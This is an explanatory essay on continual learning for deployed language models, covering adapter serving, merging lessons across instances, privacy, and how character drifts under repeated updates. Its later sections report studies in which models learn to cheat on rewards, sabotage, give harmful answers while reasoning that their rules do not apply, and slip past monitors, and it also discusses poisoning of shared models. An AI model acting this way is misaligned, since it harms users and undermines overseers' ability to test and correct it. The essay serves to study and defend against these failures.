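When Cursor releases a new checkpoint of Composer, every user of that checkpoint gets the same lessons at once. This is harder to arrange if the weights change continuously while many people use the system. *Remember*, a column in Communications of the ACM, raises the problem in discussing TITAN, a Google design in which some of a model's weights keep changing during use. The columnist, who claims no expertise in machine learning, asks how a model could develop coherently if many people were changing it at the same time. The columnist is assuming that each user's lessons go into weights that everyone shares. A company might instead keep each user's lessons separate, partly because of cost.

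### Why users share one set of weights

An ordinary language model uses all its weights to produce each token, so the processor has to read them all from memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a chip that reads 2,000 gigabytes a second needs 8 milliseconds to read them. Providers therefore process requests in batches, because a weight that has reached the processor can serve 50 users almost as quickly as one. If each of the 50 had their own full copy of the model, the weights would take up 800 gigabytes, and the hardware would have to read all of them to give each user one token.

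Adapters avoid most of this cost. If W is one of the model's matrices (a rectangular grid of weights), training leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For an input x, the output is

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. But the change to W can respond to only eight directions in the input.

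*InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how servers use this formula. They compute Wx for the whole batch at once, then add each user's own B(Ax). *S-LoRA* (2023) and *CaraServe* (2024) point out that folding every adapter into W instead would require a full copy of the model for each adapter. *LoRA Land* (2024) reports serving 25 specialised versions of a 7-billion-weight model to thousands of users from a single processor.

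Adapters still add some work. A server can't combine different users' adapters into one multiplication as it does with W, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Frequent updates add more work. Servers save intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. After an adapter changes, the saved results may no longer match it. *LOCAL* (2026) explains that each adapter may need its own set of saved results, even if several agents have processed the same text.

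Cost favours many diverging versions, because a provider can't afford a full model for every customer but can afford an adapter for each. *WASP* (2026) gives every user an adapter that keeps changing as the user's history grows, and *LOCAL* trains adapters on the user's own computer. A large group of agents working on one problem for one customer would be an exception. They could fill a whole batch by themselves, so they could all share one full set of changing weights at no extra cost.

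### How much of a personal adapter is personal

Separately trained adapters may learn much the same things. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) studied private adapters with 4.19 million weights each. They looked for directions of change shared by one group of users' adapters, then measured how much of other users' adapters those directions covered. On four tasks, 32 shared directions accounted for 54.1% to 67.9% of the adapters' total strength, compared with 0.78% for 32 random directions.

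Sui and colleagues then built a system that keeps a shared bank of components, selects from it using the person's history and current request, and learns eight numbers for each new user. It beat full private adapters on all 12 measures across six tasks. But each task had its own bank, so the results don't show how much accounts, programming and teaching have in common.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) similarly found that, on average, 69.3% of users' expertise reflected guidelines shared by their community. The researchers then tried three ways to combine agents that had each adapted to one person: merging their written contexts, merging their weights, and training a single model on everyone's data. On writing tasks, all the merged agents met personal criteria better than an unadapted agent, but they varied in how well they preserved the shared criteria.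 The researchers consider effective merging an open problem.

### What averaging does to a lesson

A company can combine lessons from its instances either before or after training. It can pool their data and train once, so the run includes the accounts team's examples alongside the programmers' and the model can learn when each applies. Or it can train each instance on its own data and average the changes, as in the update rule for Hinton's identical copies, θ + (1/N) Σ Δ(i). Some methods add the changes instead of averaging them, so the table shows both results for two instances that each change the same two weights.

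| Lessons | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | (+0.4, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The same | (+0.4, 0) | (+0.4, 0) | (+0.4, 0) | (+0.8, 0) |
| Unrelated | (+0.4, 0) | (0, +0.4) | (+0.2, +0.2) | (+0.4, +0.4) |

If the trainers taught their instance to write shorter sentences and the accounts team taught its own to write longer ones, averaging the weight changes could leave both with the original style. Averaging keeps a lesson that both instances learned at full strength but halves the strength of a lesson that only one learned. With 100 instances, that lesson would keep only a hundredth of its strength. Adding the changes preserves unrelated lessons but doubles common ones, and a change that is too large can damage the model. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that performance collapsed when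 they added adapters together and mostly recovered when they scaled the sum down to an average.

A merging method called TIES keeps conflicting changes from cancelling out. It discards the smallest changes, finds whether the positive or negative changes to each weight have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. If one instance changes a weight by +0.4 and another changes it by −0.3, a plain average gives +0.05, while TIES gives +0.4 and discards the second instance's change.

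Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, point out that averaging adapters' factors B and A separately doesn't give the average of the products BA. Suppose each factor is a single number. One instance learns B = 1 and A = 1, and another learns B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the instances have learned the same thing. But both factors average to 0, so the merged adapter does nothing. *RBLA+* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by giving every instance the same frozen A and sharing only B. Ma and colleagues let both factors train but divide the adapter's internal channels into two complementary sets in each round, which makes the average exact.

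### What happens as more copies join

Averaging works best when copies learn from similar data and synchronise often. In a training method called DiLoCo, copies start each round from the same weights, take several steps on their own data and then average their changes (*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, 2026). *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) notes that this isn't mathematically equivalent to training one model on all the data.

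In *LACCO* (2026), a model with 134 million weights, trained in rounds of 30 steps, had a loss of 2.941 with two copies, 2.961 with four, 3.029 with eight and 3.143 with 16. The total batch size stayed the same, so each copy had less data per step when there were more copies. The increase in loss seems to be smaller for larger models. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), training with four copies gave a 2% higher loss than ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 0.26% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo gave a lower loss than ordinary training for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. All these tests used far fewer than the million copies that Steinhardt imagined, although his copies would send every gradient to the server instead of training separately.

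Deployed copies would also do different jobs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine subjects, including algebra, biology and programming, and evaluated 10,866 merged models. The average loss followed

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, L∞ is the loss that the curve approaches, A sets the size of the possible improvement and b is a small correction. If b is 0, going from one specialist to five achieves 80% of the possible improvement. But this is an average across subjects, so a merged model can score better overall while doing worse than each specialist in its own field. According to the theory behind the formula, L∞ depends only on the specialists' mean update, so whatever makes one specialist different matters less and less as others join.

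Careful merging can preserve most of the specialist models' abilities. The AI company Cohere combined expert models into one with 111 billion weights, and *Command A* (2025) reports an average drop of 1.8% from the experts' scores, with the largest drop in programming. Cohere trained the experts itself and planned to merge them. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), simply merging four adapters in sequence lowered an 8-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3%, and on a programming test from 62.8% to 44.5%. TIES and another method avoided nearly all the loss in mathematics. When one of the four adapters was defective, the simple merge lost 21.7 points in mathematics instead of 10.5.

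Merging works less well for facts. Back and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each of 15 research papers. They then used one adapter alone or merged up to five, and asked the model about the papers covered. Answers were best with a single adapter and got worse with each one added, even though the merged set always included the necessary knowledge. The firm would face the same difficulty if it merged an adapter containing the expenses rule with several others.

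Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested a much larger and more varied collection, 958 adapters that members of the public had made for the same model. For each of 62 tasks, they also trained a new adapter on 100 examples. These are the average scores.

| Weights used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7% |
| The task's own adapter | 65.7% |
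| Its average with a random pool of 30 | 53.6% |
| Its average with the whole collection | 49.6% |

The average of the whole collection scored 49.5% without the task's own adapter, so including that adapter added only 0.1 points. Adjusting how much each adapter counted for each task raised accuracy to 67.5%. But the researchers got 67.2% when they replaced the public adapters with random numbers, so the tasks gained almost nothing from what other people had taught their adapters. Merging helped more when the researchers used adapters they had trained themselves on related tasks.

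Training on pooled data can avoid much of this dilution, which may be why a few malicious ratings had such a large effect in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues. Pooling is therefore better for preserving rare lessons, whether the feedback behind them is honest or dishonest.

The time between merges also matters. In a set of language tasks, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that training specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered the accuracy of the models made by merging them by at least 2.4 points. A department that waited months to share its adapter might have a better specialist that is much harder to combine with the others.

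### What customers may want to keep apart

Pooling data requires customers to hand over their records. Federated learning avoids this by having each customer's computer train on its own data and send only the change in weights to a central server. In *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation*, Zhang, Hu and Xu (2026) give protecting raw data as a reason to use federated learning.

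But a customer who shares a weight update and withholds the records may still reveal some of what they contain. If a payroll update teaches the model an employee's salary, the merged model might give that salary to another customer. O'Neill and colleagues showed that weight updates can teach a model single facts, although not very reliably. Removing names before training would help, but a combination of job title, town and salary can still identify someone.

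A provider could share only part of each adapter. *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026) trains adapters for two components of attention, the query and the value. Roughly, the query determines which earlier text the model consults, and the value determines what it takes from that text. The query adapter stays on the customer's machine, and only the value adapter goes to the server. This cuts communication by a factor of up to 7.8 compared with earlier methods, with similar or better performance. However, the split is designed for efficiency and does not prevent a confidential fact from ending up in the shared adapter.

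Customers also give conflicting instructions. One firm's meal limit is £40 and another's may be £60, and an average would be wrong for both. A pooled training run could teach the model which limit applies to which firm, but that would put both firms' policies into weights that all customers use. Local habits cause milder conflicts. A law firm may want every answer hedged, while a newspaper may want direct answers.

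Larger customers could also dominate the result. *SDFLoRA* (2026) describes a common rule that weights each participant's update by how much data that participant has. Under this rule, programmers who supplied most of the firm's feedback would again outweigh the accountants. Equal weights would protect the accountants, but would give a department with three bad examples as much influence as one with thousands of good ones.

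Sharing also has benefits. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) argue that a group can learn many tasks faster than a single system, and that when one member has a dangerous experience, the others can learn from it without repeating it. A new customer would benefit from what the assistant had learned elsewhere about reading messy spreadsheets or recovering from a failed command. Such general skills are easier to share than policies because they seldom depend on whose data they were learned from.

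### Three arrangements compared

A provider could train one shared model, give customers local adapters on a common base, or let each system learn separately. These arrangements differ in how much global context each instance has and how closely the instances agree.

| Arrangement | Global context | Agreement between instances |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Lessons from all users up to the last update, if they survive training | High after each update, for the same prompt |
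| Common base with local adapters | General lessons from everyone and local lessons from one group | High on general matters, with differences on local ones |
| Fully separate learners | Only an instance's own experience and whatever others send it | Likely to fall as their experience diverges |

A shared model comes closest to the single agent that Hinton and Patel have in mind. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the idea to up to 96 robots, which all contribute to one control system while they work. If the provider updates the weights in rounds, everyone has the same version between updates, which partly answers the columnist's question. But a shared model may know little about a particular firm, because a provider with thousands of customers would have to leave confidential records out of training. Those records contain much of the context that Patel wants an assistant to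 learn.

An error in a shared model also reaches everyone who uses it. Communications of the ACM compares deliberate poisoning of a learning model to an attack on the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. If an attacker gets a false address into a server's memory, the server will misdirect everyone who relies on it until the entry expires or somebody removes it. A false lesson in a shared model doesn't expire, and somebody would have to find the update that caused it before they could remove it.

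Local adapters suit confidential facts and local habits better. The firm could share one adapter across all three departments, giving the trainers' instance the expenses rule without giving it to other firms. If each department had its own adapter, the software would again have to choose the right ones. Back and colleagues found that several small adapters could hold more facts than one large adapter of the same total size, provided the software always chose the right one. When it chose by text similarity, the small adapters could do worse than the large one. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a way to weight adapters separately for each request, so those relevant to expenses and teaching could both contribute to the quiz.

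The common base can also keep learning. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) builds a common set of components from 500 public adapters that arrive 50 at a time, and each user needs only a few numbers to combine them. But if the base changes, existing adapters may no longer fit. Suppose an adapter adds 0.4 to a weight to make the assistant use short sentences. If the provider's next update adds another 0.4 to the same weight in the base for the same purpose, the total change is 0.8, and the sentences may become much too short. The provider would have to retrain or at least retest the adapters after each major update, which would mean checking a million adapters for a service with a million users.

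Fully separate learners best protect local knowledge, especially on customers' own machines. Soltoggio and colleagues add that the loss or failure of one learner does less harm than the failure of a central model, and that different learners can try a wider range of solutions. In their proposal, an agent with a new task could request relevant knowledge from others instead of merging with all of them. The trainers' assistant could request the expenses rule without taking on the accounts team's other lessons. It would first have to find out that the rule existed and which assistant had learned it. Finding relevant knowledge among thousands or millions of agents is a research problem in itself, and the agent that received it would still have to add it to its weights without forgetting what it had already learned.

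## Whether character survives repeated updates, and how to check

Updating an assistant's weights to teach it something may also change how it treats people, because the same weights produce its refusals, its honesty and its manner. The firm's assistant could learn the £40 rule perfectly and also become slightly more willing to hide a mistake. Most experiments on this question test a model after one further round of training, while the firm's assistant would go through hundreds. But they show how small an amount of training can change a model's character, and which tests would not detect the change.

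### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a few training examples could weaken a model's safety training. The examples gave the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant, and it then complied with harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers designed those examples deliberately, though, and few customers would supply similar ones by accident.

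Emergent misalignment can occur without any such design. In the original 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws (abstract reproduced in Willison, 2025). In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights.

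A deployed system is more likely to learn to cheat on its reward. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in the company's real coding environments, and that the ones that learned to cheat there also cooperated with malicious actors and committed sabotage. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced only part of this effect with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Composer learned two ways to cheat from its customers' reactions. Jackson and colleagues corrected both, but they don't report testing whether the model had become less honest outside coding.

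Anthropic's researchers found three remedies: preventing the cheating, mixing in varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. Whether the last one works seems to depend on how the developer does it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

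These changes can be hard to notice. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, warn that a provider may not be able to predict the problem from the training data alone. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on answers in a malicious character, in one narrow field at a time, such as health or car maintenance. The character then appeared in other fields, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly moved. Training on plain bad advice lowered those scores. A model that had become malicious could therefore pass a release test like MMLU, even if the test could detect that a model had become misinformed.

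### Looking for a persona inside the network

A developer can also look for a change of character in the model's internal activity. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite this activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

h ≈ a(1)f(1) + a(2)f(2) + … + a(m)f(m)

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer produces for a token, f(j) is the j-th feature, and a(j) is its strength. Most strengths are zero for any given token. Comparing a(j) between the old and new checkpoints on the same prompts shows which features training has strengthened.

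*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) identified several features associated with badly behaved characters. One "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly, and its strength could predict whether a model would show the effect. The firm's vendor could measure such a feature after every update and perhaps catch a problem before anything went wrong in a real conversation, but it would find only the characters it had thought to look for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that current methods for studying a network's internals assume that the network stays the same. After a million updates, a feature that once represented toxicity might represent something else, and a different feature might represent toxicity.

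Internal measurements can also help distinguish a role from a deeper change. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activity, to estimate how far models represented statements as true. It compared models trained on harmful data with models trained to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace. With 7,049 examples each, the harmful training raised the probe reading by 0.44 in a Llama model, and the Lovelace training raised it by at most 0.17. The models trained on harmful data also defended their claims more often when challenged. Playing Lovelace is very different from having stable values, but the comparison suggests that a day of character training might not cancel the effects of an equal amount of harmful data.

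Asking the model about itself takes much less effort. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, note that earlier work found a correlation between models' harmful behaviour and their self-assessments. Self-reports are therefore useful as a warning, but a model could give a reassuring report and still behave badly.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

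Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave a model a detailed character and then trained against it. They wrote a constitution, a set of rules requiring OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. The cheeses made it easy to check whether the training had worked, because the original model rarely chose them. They trained the model on documents about the rules and on answers written with the constitution in the prompt, and rewarded it for following the constitution. After this training, the model chose the listed cheeses almost every time.

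The researchers next rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were phrased as mathematics problems. Without character training, the rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps their rate was about the same as the original model's. A model trained without the rule against harm was about as slow to change, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

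By the end, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers also came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One model called a home-made knife "just a small weapon". A model can therefore still mention its rules after it has stopped following them, so checking only for those mentions in its reasoning would badly mislead a tester. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't bring back their refusals.

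Rewards for cheating on code had a similar effect. On one set of impossible programming tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats. Some of their character survived. They still cheated less than the original on short writing tasks, and they lied hardly more after the training on harmful requests than before it. But their preference for America often faded.

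Other studies give mixed results. Khursheed and colleagues cite one in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly after later capability training, and another in which a small share of conflicting data erased what a model had learned from documents about good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded good conduct in realistic situations and reported broad gains that persisted under adversarial pressure. Character seems most at risk when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. A firm may do this unintentionally, for example by rewarding a model for closing sales when its constitution requires honesty.

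### Five layers that can change

A working agent consists of more than its weights, and its character can change in several places at once. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides such an agent into five layers. The first two are pretraining and post-training alignment, which take place before release. Another is the self-narrative, a file that describes the agent's character and that the agent can often edit. The other two are its stored memory and any changes to its weights after release.

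Tallam scores each layer from 0 to 1 on how often it changes (μ), how strongly it affects later behaviour (c), how easily people can reverse a change (r) and how well they can observe one (o). The "governance load", a rough measure of how hard the layer is to supervise, is

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
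| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-narrative changes most often but is easy to supervise, since anyone can read the file and restore an old version. The numbers are illustrative, and the ranking depends on them. For example, if the vendor keeps every checkpoint and can reload one within minutes, r for the weights might be 0.9. That would reduce the weights' load from 0.90 to 0.10 and make memory the hardest layer to supervise.

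Tallam defines an agent's total drift as a weighted sum of the changes in all five layers:

D = α(1)d(1) + α(2)d(2) + … + α(5)d(5)

where d is how far a layer has moved and α is how much that layer matters for safety. Supervisors see only part of this, the observable drift. Tallam's concern is that total drift may grow much faster than observable drift, through changes that each look reasonable.

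The layers also affect one another. Suppose that during a busy month the firm edits its assistant's file to make the assistant more decisive. The assistant then stores notes about acting quickly, and the nightly training uses its quick answers to update the weights. When the firm restores the old file, the notes and weights still push the assistant towards speed. Tallam calls this a ratchet and measures it with the hysteresis ratio, the share of the drift that remains after someone reverses the visible change.

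### Restoring the description but not the behaviour

Tallam tested the idea on an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original self-description had instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version had instructions to be concise and decisive. While the edited version was active, the agent could store memories and received five messages of the kind a hurried team might send, such as a request to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

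The agent answered five difficult questions, including whether to pay a suspicious invoice and whether to release a barely tested software fix. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive manner | Thoroughness | Match with active description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited description with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
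| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The hysteresis ratio is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, so about two-thirds of the change remained. Anyone who checked only the description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

This is a small test of one model family, with five tasks and a judge from the same family. It also has no control agent that kept the original description throughout. The tested agent's memories recorded real requests for speed, and a control agent might have answered just as decisively after the same five messages. The memories alone may explain the result, in which case the edit had no lasting effect. The agent may also have been doing what its users wanted. The experiment never changed any weights, so it doesn't show how much of a change would survive in them. Tallam calls the evidence preliminary and notes that the problem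 appeared even without weight updates.

### Sixty updates that all pass

Suppose the vendor scores its assistant's consistency out of 100, starting at 95, and accepts any update that lowers the score by no more than 0.5 points. Sixty updates could each pass this test and together lower the score to 65. At Composer's fastest rate of one checkpoint every five hours, that would take less than two weeks. If the vendor also required the score to be no more than 3 points below the release checkpoint's, it would reject the seventh 0.5-point drop.

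A fixed reference also makes slow drift easier to measure. If the assistant handles 95% of 400 prompts correctly, the standard error of that score is about 1.1 points, so chance could easily hide a daily drop of 0.5 points. A drop of 30 points from the first checkpoint would be obvious. The daily comparison is still useful for catching sudden faults.

Instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, the vendor can measure how far the probabilities of all possible answers have moved. Drift from the first checkpoint is then

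D(t) = (1/n) Σ KL(π(t)(· | x(i)) ‖ π(0)(· | x(i)))

where x(1) to x(n) are fixed prompts, π(0) is the release checkpoint and π(t) is the checkpoint after t updates. To estimate it, the vendor has the current checkpoint answer each prompt many times. For every answer, it works out how much more likely the current checkpoint was to give that answer than the release checkpoint was, takes the logarithm and averages the results. If the two checkpoints behave identically on these prompts, D(t) is 0. Answers that the release checkpoint would almost never have given raise it a lot.

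Adding up each day's divergence from the day before doesn't give the divergence from the release checkpoint, because for small changes KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. If 60 equal daily updates all push in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.0001 from the previous day, the daily figures add up to 0.006, but the divergence from the release checkpoint is about 0.36.

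The formula, which averages over the new checkpoint's answers, doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. The harmless shift from "4" to "four" in the arithmetic example gives a divergence of 0.64. If compliance with a dangerous request rises from 1% in the release checkpoint to 20% in the current one, the divergence is only 0.43. Averaging over prompts can also hide rare faults, since a divergence of 5 on one prompt in 1,000 adds only 0.005 to D(t). The vendor therefore needs to report results for safety and honesty prompts separately, and look at the worst results as well as the average.

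Fixed prompts may also lack the months of notes that the assistant reads at work, and they miss changes that appear only on subjects they don't cover or late in a long task. If the model learns to recognise the prompts, it may behave differently when it sees them. A system that had changed its goals through reflection might give the same answers as before, but for different reasons. Some drift is also desirable, since an assistant that has learned the £40 rule should answer questions about expenses differently.

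The right reference checkpoint can change too. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, observes that new regulations, changing norms and newly discovered faults alter what counts as good behaviour. A vendor may then have good reason to switch to a new reference. But if it switched after every update, it would again be comparing each day's model only with the previous day's. It should therefore keep the original results and record why it changed the reference.

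### Keeping the system near its starting point

A developer can build the reference into training. *Beyond Static Models* describes a loss that combines current preferences with a penalty for moving away from earlier, approved behaviour. How well the penalty works depends on which behaviour it is anchored to, and a penalty for moving away from the previous day's model would allow the same slow decline as the daily test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, under which a system that moves too far from its tested state must be evaluated again.

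*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests filtering updates by applying each one only after a monitor has approved the output it is based on. The model would then not learn from dishonest answers that the monitor caught. An attacker could still spread a lesson over many harmless-looking examples, and a filter that checks them one at a time is less likely to detect the pattern than one that checks the whole dataset.

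The same essay proposes daily character training, which would correct drift after it happens. This training could run after the day's job-related update and before the regression tests. The process Jackson and colleagues built for Composer doesn't include it, and the essay reports no experiment with it.

A simple model shows what the proposal needs. Suppose each day's work moves a trait by an amount a, and the evening's training removes a fraction c of the total deviation. The deviation x then follows

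x(t+1) = (1 − c)(x(t) + a)

and levels off at a(1 − c)/c. If a is 0.5 points and c is 10%, it settles at 4.5 points instead of reaching 30 after 60 days. If c is 1%, it would eventually reach 49.5. The correction therefore has to be strong enough, and it has to act on the trait that is drifting, which the developer may not have noticed.

Daily correction sessions might need little data. In their persona-feature study, Wang and colleagues restored alignment in misaligned models with a few hundred harmless examples. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model that has lost its visible good behaviour regains it much faster than it first learned it.

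However, the closest test of the proposal had poor results. In one version of the experiment, Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some prompts while rewarding harmful answers on others. The character-trained models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the mathematical requests after 120 steps. In the coding experiment, continued character training didn't reduce cheating. Character training may work better against accidental drift than against a reward that opposes it.

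Corrective training may also hide misalignment instead of removing it, and so may diluting bad data with good. Owain Evans, who worked on the original emergent misalignment experiment, discusses tests of both these common remedies in an interview summarised by Qureshi. A vendor that corrected its assistant every evening would need to test it on prompts unlike those in the corrective training, including ones that resemble the work that caused the problem.

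### LifeAlign's six lessons in a row

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, address a related problem, teaching a model one set of human preferences after another without losing the earlier ones. Each training example contains a preferred answer and a rejected one. Their method multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model gets better at an example:

L = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

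Here r measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. When both models favour the answer equally, σ(r) is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25. The factor falls to 0.01 when σ(r) reaches 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on what the model hasn't yet learned and puts little pressure on the rest. The method also replays a sample of old examples.

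After each task, the method keeps the strongest directions in the change to the adapter's weights, which together account for 90% of the change's total strength, and discards the rest as noise. It then halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates, because that part could overwrite what the model learned from them, and adds the result to the model.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on six collections of preferences, one after another, covering instructions, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Another model then scored its answers. In the table, retention is the average change in the scores on earlier tasks, from just after the model learned each task to the end of the sequence.

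| Method | Retention (points) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| L2P, which learns prompts for a fixed model | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All tasks together | – | 57.0 |

L2P forgot nothing but learned little. LifeAlign kept the earlier preferences and matched joint training, with most of the improvement coming from cleaning up the updates. It also kept them when the tasks came in reverse order. On a Mistral model, though, it lost 1.7 points on the earlier tasks.

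These results suggest that learned preferences can last through several updates. But six updates are far fewer than a year of nightly ones, and the researchers prepared all six datasets in advance, leaving live use as a future aim. None of the datasets was designed to reward lying or cheating. The scores also provide little evidence about whether the model would hold to its values under pressure, or in a long task where breaking a rule would help.

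### Going back, and keeping the released file

If prevention fails, the vendor can return to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the old weights exactly but discards everything useful the model has learned since. If a false lesson arrived on day 12 and nobody noticed until day 40, returning to day 11 would discard four weeks of learning. With daily checkpoints, the vendor could find the day of the change in about six tests by repeatedly halving the range, provided the fault persisted once it had appeared. It could then retrain from the day 11 checkpoint without the bad data. But the corrupted model would have written some of the later examples, so retraining on them might reintroduce the fault.

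Rolling back the weights doesn't roll back anything else. The GPT-4.1 mini experiment suggests that old memories can keep a behaviour going, so the vendor has to restore the notes and the self-description to the same date as the weights. The vendor can't recall emails the assistant has already sent.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, offer a more precise way to undo updates. To save space, many models store each weight in only four bits, which means rounding it to one of 16 values within its block. Suppose one code stands for 0.10, and every value from 0.05 to 0.15 rounds to it. Training can move the working weight to 0.14 without changing the code in the released file. The method guarantees this by writing each working weight as

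w = w₀ + M tanh(u)

where w₀ is the released value, M is the room available and u is what training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so w can't leave its cell. The additions go into a separate file, and removing that file restores the released model exactly.

On published models, the method wrote 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts into these gaps. The researchers also taught a model with 8 billion weights six tasks in turn, replaying old material and making a new rounded file after every second task. In two runs, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every task, but it became harder to teach. In one run, its score on a newly learned task fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last.

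Keeping the same file doesn't preserve the model's character, because the limit applies to each weight separately and billions of small changes can add up to very different behaviour, as the stored facts show. Liu and colleagues accept that the updated model is a different function and don't claim that tests of the release still apply to it. Over one cycle of updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. They tested the method on knowledge, not character. The method gives the vendor a reliable fixed reference and a clean way to return to it, but the vendor still has to find out when to use them.

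### How long a test result lasts

Evaluators who test a system before release assume that customers will use the same system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares such testing to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its engine afterwards. In another version of its coding-assistant example, users occasionally push back when the assistant refuses a request. Those who do usually have legitimate reasons, so an assistant that learns from users' satisfaction gradually refuses less. The original report on its refusals is then wrong, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

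A system that is tested continuously may learn from the tests. A vendor can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data and holding some prompts back. The vendor also has to test the system with realistic memories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers can write a large artificial memory for a test, but will find it much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Testing copies of the deployed system, with their actual memories, would solve this but cost more.

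Time is another constraint. If a full safety evaluation takes a week and the vendor releases a checkpoint every five hours, the results will arrive more than 30 checkpoints late. The vendor could run short tests on every update and full evaluations at intervals, with limits on how much the system may change in between. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, attaches an expiry date to each approval and lists events that would end it early. *R-BED* doesn't require every test to run continuously, but its method of allocating monitoring has not yet been shown to work.

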